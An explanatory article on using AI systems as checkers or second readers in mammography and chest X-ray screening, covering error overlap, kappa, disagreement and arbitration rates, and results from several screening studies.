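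The cancers that were hard for radiologists were therefore slightly harder for the AI too. The small gap is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI as a checker, but the study probably understates the overlap. Experts counted a cancer as missed only if they could see it on the earlier mammogram, which left out those that nobody could see even in hindsight. Screening also eventually found all 729 cancers, so none were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The Google system that Warren and colleagues tested located few interval cancers, many of which leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram.

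Some tests of AI checkers accidentally avoid the problem of shared errors. In *Beyond the First Read*, Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks for abnormalities a radiologist has overlooked on a chest X-ray. To imitate oversights, they deleted one mark at random from about 30% of the abnormal images radiologists had marked. The system recovered 78% of the deleted findings, and 44% of its suggestions were correct. But random deletion is as likely to remove an obvious finding as a faint one, whereas radiologists mostly overlook faint ones. The system would probably do worse on real oversights, especially because it learned from radiologists' marks.

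Still, people and AI systems don't find all the same things difficult. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI system and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and the 11 that a radiologist missed had a median size of 21 mm. This suggests that the AI could catch some fairly large cancers that people overlook, while people catch small ones that the AI overlooks. The sample is small, though, and because it includes only disagreements, it can't show how many cancers both would miss.

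### A weaker checker can be more useful

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), three reliability researchers set out the mathematics for a radiologist who uses a computer aid. Their formula for the chance that both overlook a cancer also works for two separate readers:

P(both miss) = human miss rate × AI miss rate + covariance

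The covariance measures whether the cancers that are hard for one reader are also hard for the other. It is zero when the readers' errors are independent. In that case, two readers who each miss 20% of the cancers both miss 4% of them. In the example where the AI system catches only 4 of the human's 16 missed cancers, both miss the other 12, or 15% of the 80, so the covariance is 15 minus 4, or 11 percentage points. It can be negative if the AI does best on the cancers that people find hardest.

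Strigini and colleagues separate two benefits of a second reader. One is redundancy, which means a second look can catch a random lapse of attention even if both readers have the same strengths and weaknesses. The other is diversity, which means a reader with different weaknesses can catch cancers that the first reader would probably miss every time. They argue that a tool that is good at detecting the cancers people find hardest could be very useful, even if it were much worse on most others.

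In the 10,000-woman example, an AI with only 60% sensitivity might catch 12 of the 16 cancers that the human misses, while the AI with 80% sensitivity catches 4. Their disagreement rates would be similar despite this difference, at 8.0% and 7.7%. But the less sensitive AI would also clear 28 of the 64 cancers that the human flags, so it would be a good checker only if arbitrators rarely let its mistakes overrule the human.

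Strigini and colleagues give their own example, with invented but realistic numbers, of a radiologist reading mammograms marked by a computer. Nine tenths of the cancers are easy to detect and one tenth are difficult. The computer fails to mark 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. The radiologist misses 14% of easy cancers with a correct mark and 18% without one, so the computer's failures hardly matter for these cancers. They matter a great deal for difficult cancers, of which the radiologist misses 40% with a correct mark and 90% without one.

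Overall, the radiologist misses 18.9% of cancers. If the designers made the computer ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer, that figure would fall only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are far less common, would lower it to 17.1%. A designer who tried only to raise the computer's average accuracy might well concentrate on the easy cancers, where improvement helps the radiologist less.

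### When disagreement is a sign of a poor reader

A checker whose strengths differ from the human's will sometimes disagree, but frequent disagreement may also mean that the checker is bad. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) shows that people who agree more with their peers tend to be more accurate.

Their reasoning is that two people answering a yes-or-no question agree if both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their errors are independent, the chance of agreement is:

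P(agree) = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If a colleague is right 80% of the time, a reader who is right 90% of the time agrees with the colleague on 74% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 56%. The more accurate reader agrees more often as long as the colleague is right more than half the time. In simulations, Kurvers and colleagues found that this usually held even when people's errors were correlated.

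They also checked the idea against 101 radiologists' 15,655 judgements of 155 mammograms. The correlation between a radiologist's accuracy and average agreement with the others was 0.56. For 40 dermatologists judging possible skin cancers, it was 0.83. The worst readers erred in many different ways, so they resembled each other less than the best readers did.

Measuring a reader's average agreement with a large group is a useful way to spot weak readers when a programme has no record of who was right. But it works only on cases that most readers get right. Greater agreement did not go with greater accuracy on the cases that most readers get wrong, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked". Wicked cases include some of the cancers for which a programme most needs a different kind of reader. It also can't show what a checker would add to a particular radiologist's reading, because it is an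 average over the whole group.

Research on pooled judgements explains why skill and diversity both matter. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms using several voting rules. The combined decisions found more cancers and caused fewer false alarms than single radiologists did, and outperformed even the best radiologist in the group. One radiologist's mistake does not change the result of a vote if most of the others get that case right. However, the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a later study in which a group could do worse than its best doctor if the doctors' accuracies differed too much.

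*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with doctors and five language models from 2023 and 2024, using 2,133 written case descriptions. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual doctor still named it 30% to 38% of the time. Adding even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally improved a group of doctors' diagnoses slightly. Two models also gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a doctor did.

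Part of this benefit doesn't carry over to screening. When there are thousands of possible diagnoses, two wrong answers usually differ, so correct answers get more votes. A screening reader either flags a woman or clears her, so two readers who both get her case wrong must agree.

### What agreement and kappa leave out

Studies of two readers often report their raw agreement, the share of cases on which they make the same decision. This is 100% minus the disagreement rate, so it has the same problems. It is also high for almost any pair of screening readers, because both clear nearly everyone.

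Cohen's kappa is a common correction. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two readers would reach by chance if they flagged the same numbers of women as before, but at random:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the first version of the 10,000-woman example, each reader flags 4.6% of the women, so they would agree on 91.2% of cases by chance. They actually agree on 92.1%, which gives a kappa of only 0.10.

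The table compares six AI checkers for the same human reader. All except the random checker have a false-positive rate of 4%. The random checker flags as many women as the human does but picks them at random, so its rate is about 4.6%. The copy makes the same decisions as the human.

| AI checker | Disagreement rate | Missed cancers it catches (of 16) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 7.9% | 12.8 | 0.10 |
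| Misses most of the same cancers as the human | 7.7% | 4 | 0.12 |
| Independent on cancers, shares half its false alarms | 4.2% | 12.8 | 0.52 |
| Weaker, but good at the human's missed cancers | 8.0% | 12 | 0.07 |
| Flags at random | 8.8% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Copy of the human | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The random checker disagrees with the human more than any other in the table, and it is useless. It occasionally catches a missed cancer, but only about one in 600 of its AI-only flags is for a woman with cancer. An arbitrator would do just as well by picking women at random from those the human had cleared. The copy is equally useless, however accurate the human is, because it never disagrees.

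Kappa separates the copy from the random checker, but it doesn't reliably rank the useful checkers between them. The AI with independent errors has a kappa of 0.10, close to the random checker's 0. If it shares half its false alarms with the human, its kappa rises to 0.52, although it catches the same number of missed cancers. Choosing the checker with the highest or lowest kappa would not work either, because those are the copy and the random checker.

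The disagreement rate does not take into account which patients have cancer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy et al., 2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between first and second readers, which researchers conventionally describe as substantial agreement. The first reader was either a radiologist or an AI system, and the second was a radiologist who could see the first reader's marks. In 1,760 double readings, the second readers dismissed 206 of the first readers' flags, of which 193 were false alarms and 13 were cancers. They added 75 flags of their own, of which 20 were cancers and 55 were false alarms. Kappa would have been the same if all 206 dismissed flags had been cancers.

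In the same study, agreement was 93% when a radiologist read first and 80% when the AI did. The final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (81% correct, compared with 85%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. The extra disagreement was therefore mostly noise, but establishing this required knowing the patients' diagnoses.

Researchers who compare computer vision with human vision use a better version of kappa, calculated from whether each observer was right or wrong on each case rather than from the answers themselves (*LAION-C*, 2025). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that this kappa is a rescaled covariance, so it measures much the same thing as the covariance in the formula for shared misses. For the 80 cancers in the example, it is 0 for the AI with independent errors and 0.69 for the AI that catches only 4 missed cancers. The calculation has to leave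 out the healthy women, because across all 10,000 women the two values are 0.01 and 0.03.

On ordinary images, the overlap between an AI system's errors and a person's seems to depend heavily on the task and the model. In *LAION-C*, the values for vision models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the highest values were between 0.54 and 0.59, above the average of 0.49 for two people. A screening programme therefore shouldn't assume that an AI system's errors will be very different from a person's, or very similar, and would need to measure the overlap on mammograms, with its own readers.

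Even this version of kappa can't identify a good checker without other information, because it removes the effect of accuracy. The random checker's errors are independent of the human's, so it scores 0, the same as the excellent AI with independent errors. The share of the human's missed cancers that each one flags separates the two much better, at 80% for the AI and about 5% for the random checker. Calculating that share requires knowing which cancers the human missed, and many of them are found only months or years after the screen.

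## How often AI readers disagree with radiologists

Researchers can count disagreements between AI systems and radiologists right away, while it can take years to learn which cancers a radiologist missed. Published disagreement rates range from 0.9% of examinations to more than 18%. Most of that spread depends on how readily each system flags a case, what the humans have already decided by then, and which cases the researchers count, and has little to do with how good the AI systems are.

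### Replacing one of the two readers

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, took the records of 275,900 British and Hungarian mammograms and replaced the second reader's decision with that of an AI system called Mia. With two human readers, 3.3% of cases had gone to arbitration. With Mia as the second reader, 12.3% would have gone, an increase of roughly 25,000 cases.

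Even so, the AI system, Mia, would have saved a lot of work. For every 100 women, two radiologists do 200 readings and 3.3 arbitrations, while a radiologist paired with Mia does 100 readings and 12.3 arbitrations. That is about 45% less work if an arbitration takes as long as an ordinary reading, and 30% less if it takes as long as four.

The comparison overstates how much more often an AI system disagrees than a human colleague would. The human second readers could look up the first reader's decision, which probably lowered their disagreement rate, but Mia did not have that information. Mia's false-positive rate was also almost five percentage points higher than the first readers'.

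The study can't show how useful the extra disputes were. No arbitrator had looked at most of the newly disputed cases, so Sharma and colleagues used the human second reader's original decision. That reader had agreed with the first reader, since otherwise the case would have gone to arbitration. This method therefore decided every new dispute against Mia, and none of the new cases that only Mia flagged could add to the number of cancers detected.

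The rate in Western Australia was higher still. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* (2023) tested a commercial AI system on 108,970 consecutive mammograms from the state's screening programme. The AI system and the radiologist disagreed on 20,120 of them (18.5%) that had never gone to arbitration. The full rate is at least that high, because this count leaves out any disagreements on cases that the human readers had themselves sent to arbitration. If arbitrators had recalled every woman with cancer among the 20,120, the programme would have found 7.30 cancers per 1,000 screens instead of 6.97. That gain of about 36 cancers, or one for every 560 disagreements, is an upper limit, because real arbitrators would have missed some.

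Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between studies. If the AI system flags a share *a* of all women and the human flags a share *h*, the disagreement rate has to lie between two limits:

|a − h| ≤ disagreement rate ≤ a + h

If a radiologist flags 5% of women and disagrees with an AI system about 18.5% of women, the AI system must flag at least 13.5%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mia flagged 14.6% of women in Scotland, while ordinary double reading recalled 4.5%. Even if Mia had flagged every woman recalled by double reading, the two would have disagreed on about 10% of women.

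A Danish study tested an AI system at a setting where it flags no more women than a radiologist does. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) replaced the first reader with the Transpara system in the records of 257,671 mammograms. They chose one operating point to match the first readers' specificity and a looser one to match their sensitivity. Danish readers work blinded, so the human and AI rates are easier to compare than in Britain.

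| | Two radiologists | AI, stricter setting | AI, looser setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration rate | 2.9% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Extra arbitrations | – | 2,841 | 5,831 |
| Recall rate | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Cancers among recalled women | 1,509 | 1,522 | 1,555 |

At the stricter setting, Transpara flagged 2.7% of women, the same share as the first readers it replaced, yet arbitrations rose by 38%. Since nearly all of the women were healthy, this is most likely because the AI system's false alarms overlapped less with the second reader's than another radiologist's would have. The 13 additional cancers detected are well within the range of chance. At the looser setting, the AI system helped detect 46 more cancers, with 127 more arbitrations and 37 more recalls for each.

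Those estimates are uncertain because the researchers had to simulate many of the arbitrators' decisions. Where no arbitrator had seen a case, they assumed one would be as accurate as the real arbitrators had been on disputes between humans. Warren and colleagues avoided this problem by having human readers settle the disputes. The Danish study also counted an interval cancer as detected by the AI system whenever the system flagged the right woman, even if it marked the wrong spot.

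At the looser setting, Transpara and the first readers each flagged 1,301 of the 2,041 cancers. Transpara flagged 100 fewer of the cancers found at screening and 100 more of the interval cancers, so the two must have disagreed on at least 200. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports the same pattern for another AI system, which flagged three times as many interval cancers as the first readers but about 7% fewer of those found at screening. This pattern is partly due to the definitions, because a cancer counts as found at screening only if the human readers recalled the woman, and most interval cancers are in women they did not recall.

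The rate also depends on which radiologist the AI system works with. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) tested that other system, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, on 249,402 mammograms from the same region. At the same operating point, arbitrations rose by 0.99 percentage points when the system replaced the first reader and by 1.22 points when it replaced the second. Second readers in Denmark are usually more senior, and replacing them lowered sensitivity by 1.6 points, while replacing first readers made no clear difference.

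The same study tried a design in which the AI system alone decided on the half of mammograms with the lowest or highest scores. Arbitrations fell by 0.88 points, but half of the cases had no radiologist who could disagree with the AI system, so the drop does not mean that the AI system and the radiologists agreed more often.

Rates from old mammograms may not hold in live use either. Mia flagged 14.6% of women in live use at the Scottish clinic, up from 13.0% at the same operating point in an earlier study of the clinic's records. De Vries and colleagues suspect that natural variation or a software update on the X-ray machines caused the difference. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. The mammograms in that run differed enough from the older ones that the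 system needed a new threshold.

### Letting the AI system count only when it agrees

One way to limit arbitration is to ignore the AI system whenever it disagrees with the first reader. In this "supporting reader" design, which Oberije and colleagues modelled, a second person then reads the case, as in ordinary double reading.

Ng and colleagues cite results for this design from an earlier study of Mia. Arbitrations fell from 3.4% of cases with two human readers to 1.8%, and up to 87% of cases no longer needed a second human reading. Mia and the first reader disagreed on the other 13% or more, about the same rate as when Mia was a full second reader. The design sends these disagreements to a second human reader first, which costs less than sending them straight to arbitration. Out of 1,000 women, at least 130 would get a second human reading and 18 would go to arbitration.

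The drawback is that the AI system can hardly ever catch a cancer that two radiologists would have missed. Suppose the first reader overlooks a tumour and the AI system flags it. A second radiologist then reads the mammogram in the ordinary way. If she overlooks the tumour too, the woman gets a normal result because both radiologists cleared the case, although nobody has examined the spot the AI system marked. If she sees the tumour, she would also have seen it in ordinary double reading.

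The design can miss cancers, however, because no second radiologist looks at a case that the first reader and the AI system both clear. In the study by Oberije and colleagues, per 10,000 women, the supporting reader found about one fewer cancer and recalled 28 fewer women than two radiologists did. It also cut the reading workload by 42.5%. The loss in cancer detection was within the researchers' limit of a 5% relative drop.

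A larger loss is that the programme would still miss cancers the AI system had flagged. The AI system flagged 41% of the interval cancers in those records, but ordinary double reading had cleared most of these women. In this simulation, almost all of those flags would therefore have led to the same normal result, even where the AI system had marked the right spot.

Live use might go better than these simulations. A second radiologist who receives only disputed cases knows that either a colleague or the AI system saw something, and may look harder. The programme could also show her the AI system's mark. But settling a dispute is a different job from reading a mammogram afresh, and the old records can't show how well she would do it.

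A more cautious version uses the AI system as the second reader only when both it and the first reader clear the case. A second radiologist reads every case that the first one flags. De Vries and colleagues simulated both versions in Scotland, where routine reading had found 106 cancers. The original version saved 44% of the reading work and missed one of these cancers, while the cautious version saved 37% and missed none. With so few cancers, the difference in missed cancers could easily be chance.

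### Adding an AI system to two human readers

Programmes that want to find the additional cancers can keep both radiologists and review the cases that only the AI system flags. Three programmes have tried this during live screening, so they could recall women and find out who had cancer. The table is calculated from the results of Ng and colleagues (Hungary), de Vries and colleagues (Scotland), and Lehnen and colleagues (Germany).

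| | Hungary, pilots | Hungary, live use | Scotland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,112 | 15,953 | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Extra cases to review | 1,024 | 1,186 | 1,345 | 861 |
| Share of women | 11.2% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Extra recalls | 22 | 48 | 55 | 149 |
| Extra cancers | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Reviews per extra cancer | 79 | 108 | 122 | 86 |
| Recalls per extra cancer | 1.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

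The Hungarian roll-out began with a smaller pilot at one site, where the AI system flagged 10.6% of cases. The larger pilot includes those women, so the roll-out as a whole found 24 additional cancers from 70 additional recalls.

The number of reviews needed to find one cancer is fairly similar across the programmes, and the differences could be chance because so few cancers were found. Recall rates varied more, with reviewers recalling 2% of the women in the Hungarian pilots, 4% in Hungarian live use and in Scotland, and 17% in Germany. The harm that AI-only flags did to healthy women therefore depended much more on who reviewed the flags than on the number of flags.

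The Hungarian clinics had moved to a stricter operating point before live use, which should have made each flag more likely to be correct. Yet the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 59% to 23%, possibly because the clinics also changed how they reviewed the flags. In the larger pilot, three radiologists reviewed every flagged case after the women had received normal results, which may have made the radiologists reluctant to call them back. In live use, one radiologist decided each case before the woman received her results.

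The definition of an "AI-only flag" varied slightly from place to place. In Hungary and Scotland, it was any case that the AI system flagged after the programme had decided not to recall the woman. This included cases that one radiologist had flagged before an arbitrator cleared them. Four of the eleven additional cancers in Scotland had already been through arbitration, so human readers had disagreed about those cases before the AI system flagged them.

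In Germany, every case that either radiologist flagged went to the consensus conference anyway, so the 861 additional cases were flagged only by the AI system. These were less than half of the disagreements. The AI system flagged 1,223 cases in total, of which at least one radiologist also flagged 362, and it cleared another 1,041 that the radiologists flagged. It therefore disagreed with the pair of radiologists about 1,902 women, or 12.4%. The 5.6% figure is lower only because it omits human-only flags, which create no extra work in this design.

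Lehnen and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the AI system had replaced one of the radiologists. The conference would have discussed 1,848 cases, recalled 704 women and found 110 cancers. Using the AI system alongside both radiologists meant 416 more discussions, 134 more recalls and five more cancers found. These numbers are rough because the researchers used an average of ten readers instead of any real one.

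Finding the ten cancers that only the AI system detected may also be less useful than it appears. Nine were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly and responds to hormone treatment. Finding them early may help some of the women, but others might never have had symptoms. None of the three programmes has followed women long enough to show whether the additional detections reduce interval cancers.

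The Scottish researchers recorded why reviewers dismissed flags. In 54% of the dismissed cases, the flagged area had not noticeably changed since earlier mammograms. In another 30%, the area looked harmless, and in 7% it was calcium in a blood vessel. Although two or three senior readers took part in each review, 63% of reviews took less than 30 seconds.

Information that the AI system did not use therefore explains more than half of the dismissed flags. A version that compared new mammograms with old ones might disagree much less often and miss few extra cancers. At a woman's first screening, the radiologist has no earlier screening mammograms to compare either. Google's system did particularly well on first screens in the British records, with 39% fewer recalls and 9% more cancers found. Rough (2026), in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*, reports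 that BreastScreen NSW in Australia will replace one of its two radiologists with an AI system for all first-time screens. Recalls fell by 20% during the staged introduction.

De Vries and colleagues also combined the added reader with the cautious form of the supporting reader. The AI system replaces the second radiologist when it and the first reader both clear a case. At a separate, stricter operating point, it also flags cases for senior readers to review if the programme has decided against recall. Compared with ordinary double reading, this would have found 10.4% more cancers with almost the same recall rate. It would have cut the number of human readings by 31% if one person did each review, or by 19% if three did. The reviews and the additional cancers were real, but the savings were simulated. The figures also exclude women whose mammograms the AI system rejected, about a tenth of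 those it received.

### Alerts for strong disagreement only

The German safety net in the study by Eisemann and colleagues had a much lower disagreement rate because its developers set it to flag only about 1.5% of examinations. Among 260,739 women, the AI rated 3,959 mammograms as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw alerts in 2,233 of these cases, or 0.9% of all examinations, and accepted 1,077 of them, just under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

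The alerts found one cancer for every 11 issued, compared with one for every 79 to 122 reviews when an AI system was an added reader. One reason is the strict threshold for alerts. Another is that an alert could appear after only one radiologist had read the mammogram, whereas an added reader gets only the cases that two radiologists and an arbitrator have already cleared.

Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the mammograms that the AI system rated as highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unclassified and 16 seconds on those it tagged as normal.

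Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women with cancer, but the researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up. If many of these women had a visible tumour, the safety net disagreed too often for the radiologists to make good use of its alerts, even though its rate of disagreement was low. If few did, rejecting the alerts spared healthy women a recall.

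The alert rate also depended on how radiologists used the software. They could choose the AI-supported program or their usual one for each examination. Some used the AI program to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, where they would see no alerts. The safety net would probably have produced more disagreements if all the radiologists had used the AI program for every examination.

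This habit also made it hard to compare women whose mammograms were read with AI and those read without it. After a statistical correction, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, with a slightly lower recall rate. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, the early form that may never spread. The 204 cancers found after a radiologist accepted an alert come to 0.8 per 1,000, so the safety net could account for most of the gain, but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000.

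### Second readings of chest X-rays

An AI second reader of chest X-rays has to compare its findings with the radiologist's written report. One such program, ChestEye Quality, analyses an X-ray after the radiologist has finished and flags it if the report seems to have left something out. Because it flags nothing when its findings match the report, the radiologist sees far fewer suggestions than with software that marks every image in advance.

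*AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (Ohlmann-Knafo, Ramanauskas et al., 2022) tested an AI program on 247 images from a public collection. Eight readers, half of them still in training, recorded whether each image showed a lung nodule, a small round shadow that can be an early cancer. On average, each reader missed 53 nodules, about a third of the total. The software flagged 42% of the misses, but accepting all its false alarms would have lowered the readers' specificity from 76% to 66%.

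The researchers then had another radiologist check the flags and pass on only the convincing ones. This filter kept 19 of the 22 nodules that the software had recovered for the average reader. Specificity fell by three percentage points instead of ten.

The software helped most with faint nodules. It raised the share detected from 44% to 76% in the second-faintest of five groups, while nobody had missed any of the most obvious nodules. Its overall result of 42% is well below the 78% that Vutukuri and colleagues reported for randomly deleted findings. The systems and images differ, but the gap is consistent with real oversights being harder to catch.

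About 60% of the test images contained a nodule, far more than in an ordinary clinic. If 20 of 1,000 patients had one, and the readers and software performed as they did in the test, the readers would miss about seven nodules. The software would flag three of those seven, along with 98 patients who have no nodule. With the filter, the reporting radiologist would see only about 30 of those false alarms, but the radiologist doing the filtering would still have to look at all 98.

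## Who settles a disagreement, and whether the right side wins

In the chest X-ray test, the radiologist who filtered the software's flags acted as an arbitrator and kept most of the nodules that the software had recovered. Arbitrators in breast screening have a harder job because so few of the disputed cases are cancer. If the first reader misses a cancer and an AI second reader flags it, the flag helps only if an arbitrator upholds it. In the most detailed study so far, arbitration removed almost all of the AI system's initial advantage.

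### Rules for a disputed case

A programme needs no arbitrator if it recalls every woman whom either reader flags, as the Dutch programme did, or only the women whom both readers flag. Under any other rule, a third reader working alone, or a pair or panel that has to reach a consensus, must look at the disputed cases again.

The table compares these rules for the earlier example of 10,000 women whose two readers are equally accurate and make independent errors. The arbitrator in the last row is hypothetical and recalls 80% of the disputed women who have cancer and 20% of those who don't.

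| Rule | Cancers found (of 80) | Healthy women recalled | Disputes to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader flags | 77 | 778 | 0 |
| Recall only if both flag | 51 | 16 | 0 |
| Toss a coin over each dispute | 64 | 397 | 787 |
| Skilled arbitrator | 72 | 168 | 787 |

If two equally accurate readers settle their disagreements by tossing a coin, they will be as accurate, on average, as one reader working alone. This holds however much their errors overlap, because they keep half of the flags that only one of them raised. So a second reader followed by arbitration beats a single reader only if the arbitrator can tell disputed cancers from disputed false alarms better than chance.

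Some programmes arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, as well as disputes. Norway does this, and its consensus discussions cleared 3,234 such women. Martiniussen and colleagues reported that 54 of them (1.7%) had been diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round, about three times the rate among women whom neither reader had flagged. The extra step spared many healthy women a recall, but probably delayed some diagnoses.

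British services choose their own policy. Of the five services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three arbitrated only disputes and two arbitrated all recalls. Only one of the five used blinded reading. *Breast screening reporting and arbitration* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2021) drew on surveys of 49 units and recommended blinded reading for all, because it best shows how each reader performs.

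There is little evidence on whether a single arbitrator or a group does better. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports that in Coventry, where a third reader settled disputes, 5,635 arbitrations led to 1,519 recalls and found 128 cancers, or one cancer for every 44 disputes. Robinson and Johnston studied consensus meetings in Northern Ireland, which found one for every 20. The groups may have judged better, or the readers there may have disagreed about cases that were more suspicious to begin with.

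*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021) describes the German conference, where both original readers meet with a third doctor, who also carries out the follow-up tests. This lets a radiologist who flagged a case explain to the others what worried her. An AI system can't easily do this, so when it flags a case, the doctors usually have only a mark on the image.

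### What arbitration did to the AI system's extra cancers

Warren and colleagues tested whether real human arbitrators uphold an AI reader's flags. They compared two versions of double reading for each of 45,602 women from two London centres. The human arm used the decisions of the two people who originally read each mammogram. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's AI system.

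Twenty-two readers then arbitrated the cases in pairs, following each centre's own rule about which cases needed arbitration. They completed 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. The pairs looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous round before they saw the original readers' notes. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes the system had drawn around suspicious areas. Because the same people arbitrated both arms under the same conditions, the comparison is much fairer than one between new decisions and old records.

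The researchers followed the women for 39 months. In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two readers flagged the woman.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
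| Healthy women cleared (44,879) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 women with cancer and the human arm 403, a difference of 70. After arbitration, the numbers were 356 and 347, a difference of nine, which could easily be chance. The AI arm met the study's main goal of being no more than five percentage points worse than the human arm on sensitivity and specificity. But Warren and colleagues had also hoped it would find cancers earlier, and concluded that it did not.

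The first row of the table starts at 100% in the human arm because the programme could find those cancers only if one of its readers had flagged them. The new arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352, although the programme had recalled all of these women at the time. The outcome of a dispute therefore depends partly on who settles it. The new arbitrators also knew that no patient's care depended on their answer, which may have affected how they worked.

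Arbitration also prevented many false recalls. The arbitrators overruled the AI system on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, and on 93 women with cancer. That is about 25 healthy women spared a recall for each cancer dismissed. Upholding every AI flag would have more than doubled the false recalls in the AI arm.

The programme had found 13 of those 93 cancers at that screen. Another 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the women. The AI system had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. In the other 48, it had marked at least one cancer correctly, although in 20 of these women it had also marked other places.

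Those 48 are a better estimate than 93 of what the arbitrators could have gained by trusting the AI system more. That gain, about one for every 1,000 women in the study, would have been worthwhile. Even 48 may be too high, because for cancers that appeared later, the experts had outlined the area where the tumour was eventually found, and a mark in that area doesn't prove that anything suspicious was visible at the time.

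### Why arbitrators overrule correct flags

Earlier mammograms are one likely cause. Google's system uses only the current images, whereas the arbitrators could check whether a suspicious area had changed since the last round. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. An unchanged area is usually harmless, so this check works well for dismissing false alarms, but a slow-growing cancer may also look much the same after three years.

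The arbitrators said that earlier images had changed their decision in about two thirds of the overruled cancers that had such images (the paper gives both 66% and 71%), compared with 60% of all the AI arm's arbitrations that had them. The gap is small, so earlier images probably influenced most decisions, right or wrong, and were not a special problem for these cancers.

Wrong marks may also have distracted the arbitrators. The AI system averaged 1.27 wrong marks per overruled cancer case, compared with 0.52 per cancer case overall. Part of this difference arises because the AI system had marked only the wrong place in many of the overruled cases, so each of those had at least one wrong mark.

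Wrong marks seem to be much less common when a cancer is already visible. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI system failed to locate only 4% of the malignant lesions in a test set. Human readers had a median error rate of 63% on the lesions the AI failed to locate.

Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may also have been unable to see why the AI system had flagged a case. Its boxes did not show a score or the type of abnormality. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five answers. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many harmless calcium deposits, and twelve said it was unreliable when there were earlier images.

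None of this shows that better explanations would have changed the decisions. Arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI system's assessment in 87% of the overruled cancer cases, compared with 48% of all cases they settled in the AI arm, but people who have just overruled an assessment will naturally say they are dissatisfied with it.

The arbitrators may also have given the AI system less weight than they would give a colleague, a tendency called automation neglect. Among the women whose cancers appeared later, they upheld flags for 21 of 51 in the human arm (41%) and 31 of 124 in the AI arm (25%). Marks in the wrong place could explain much of this gap. If nearly all the 36 wrongly marked cancers were among the 124, leaving them out would raise the AI arm's share to about 35%. The comparison is rough, because the human readers must have flagged some wrong places too.

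### Whether the extra arbitrations cancel the time saved

The AI system raised the arbitration rate from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disputes, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the centre that arbitrated every flag. Human readers at the second centre already flagged more women, perhaps because they knew that every flag would be reviewed, so replacing one of them with the AI added fewer cases.

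Warren and colleagues report that the AI arm needed 36% less reading time at the first centre and 44% less at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as an ordinary reading. But that assumption gives savings of only 33% and 34%. At the first centre, the human arm needed 46,038 ordinary readings and 891 arbitrations, which take as much time as 50,493 ordinary readings. The AI arm needed 23,019 ordinary readings and 2,158 arbitrations, equivalent to 33,809 ordinary readings.

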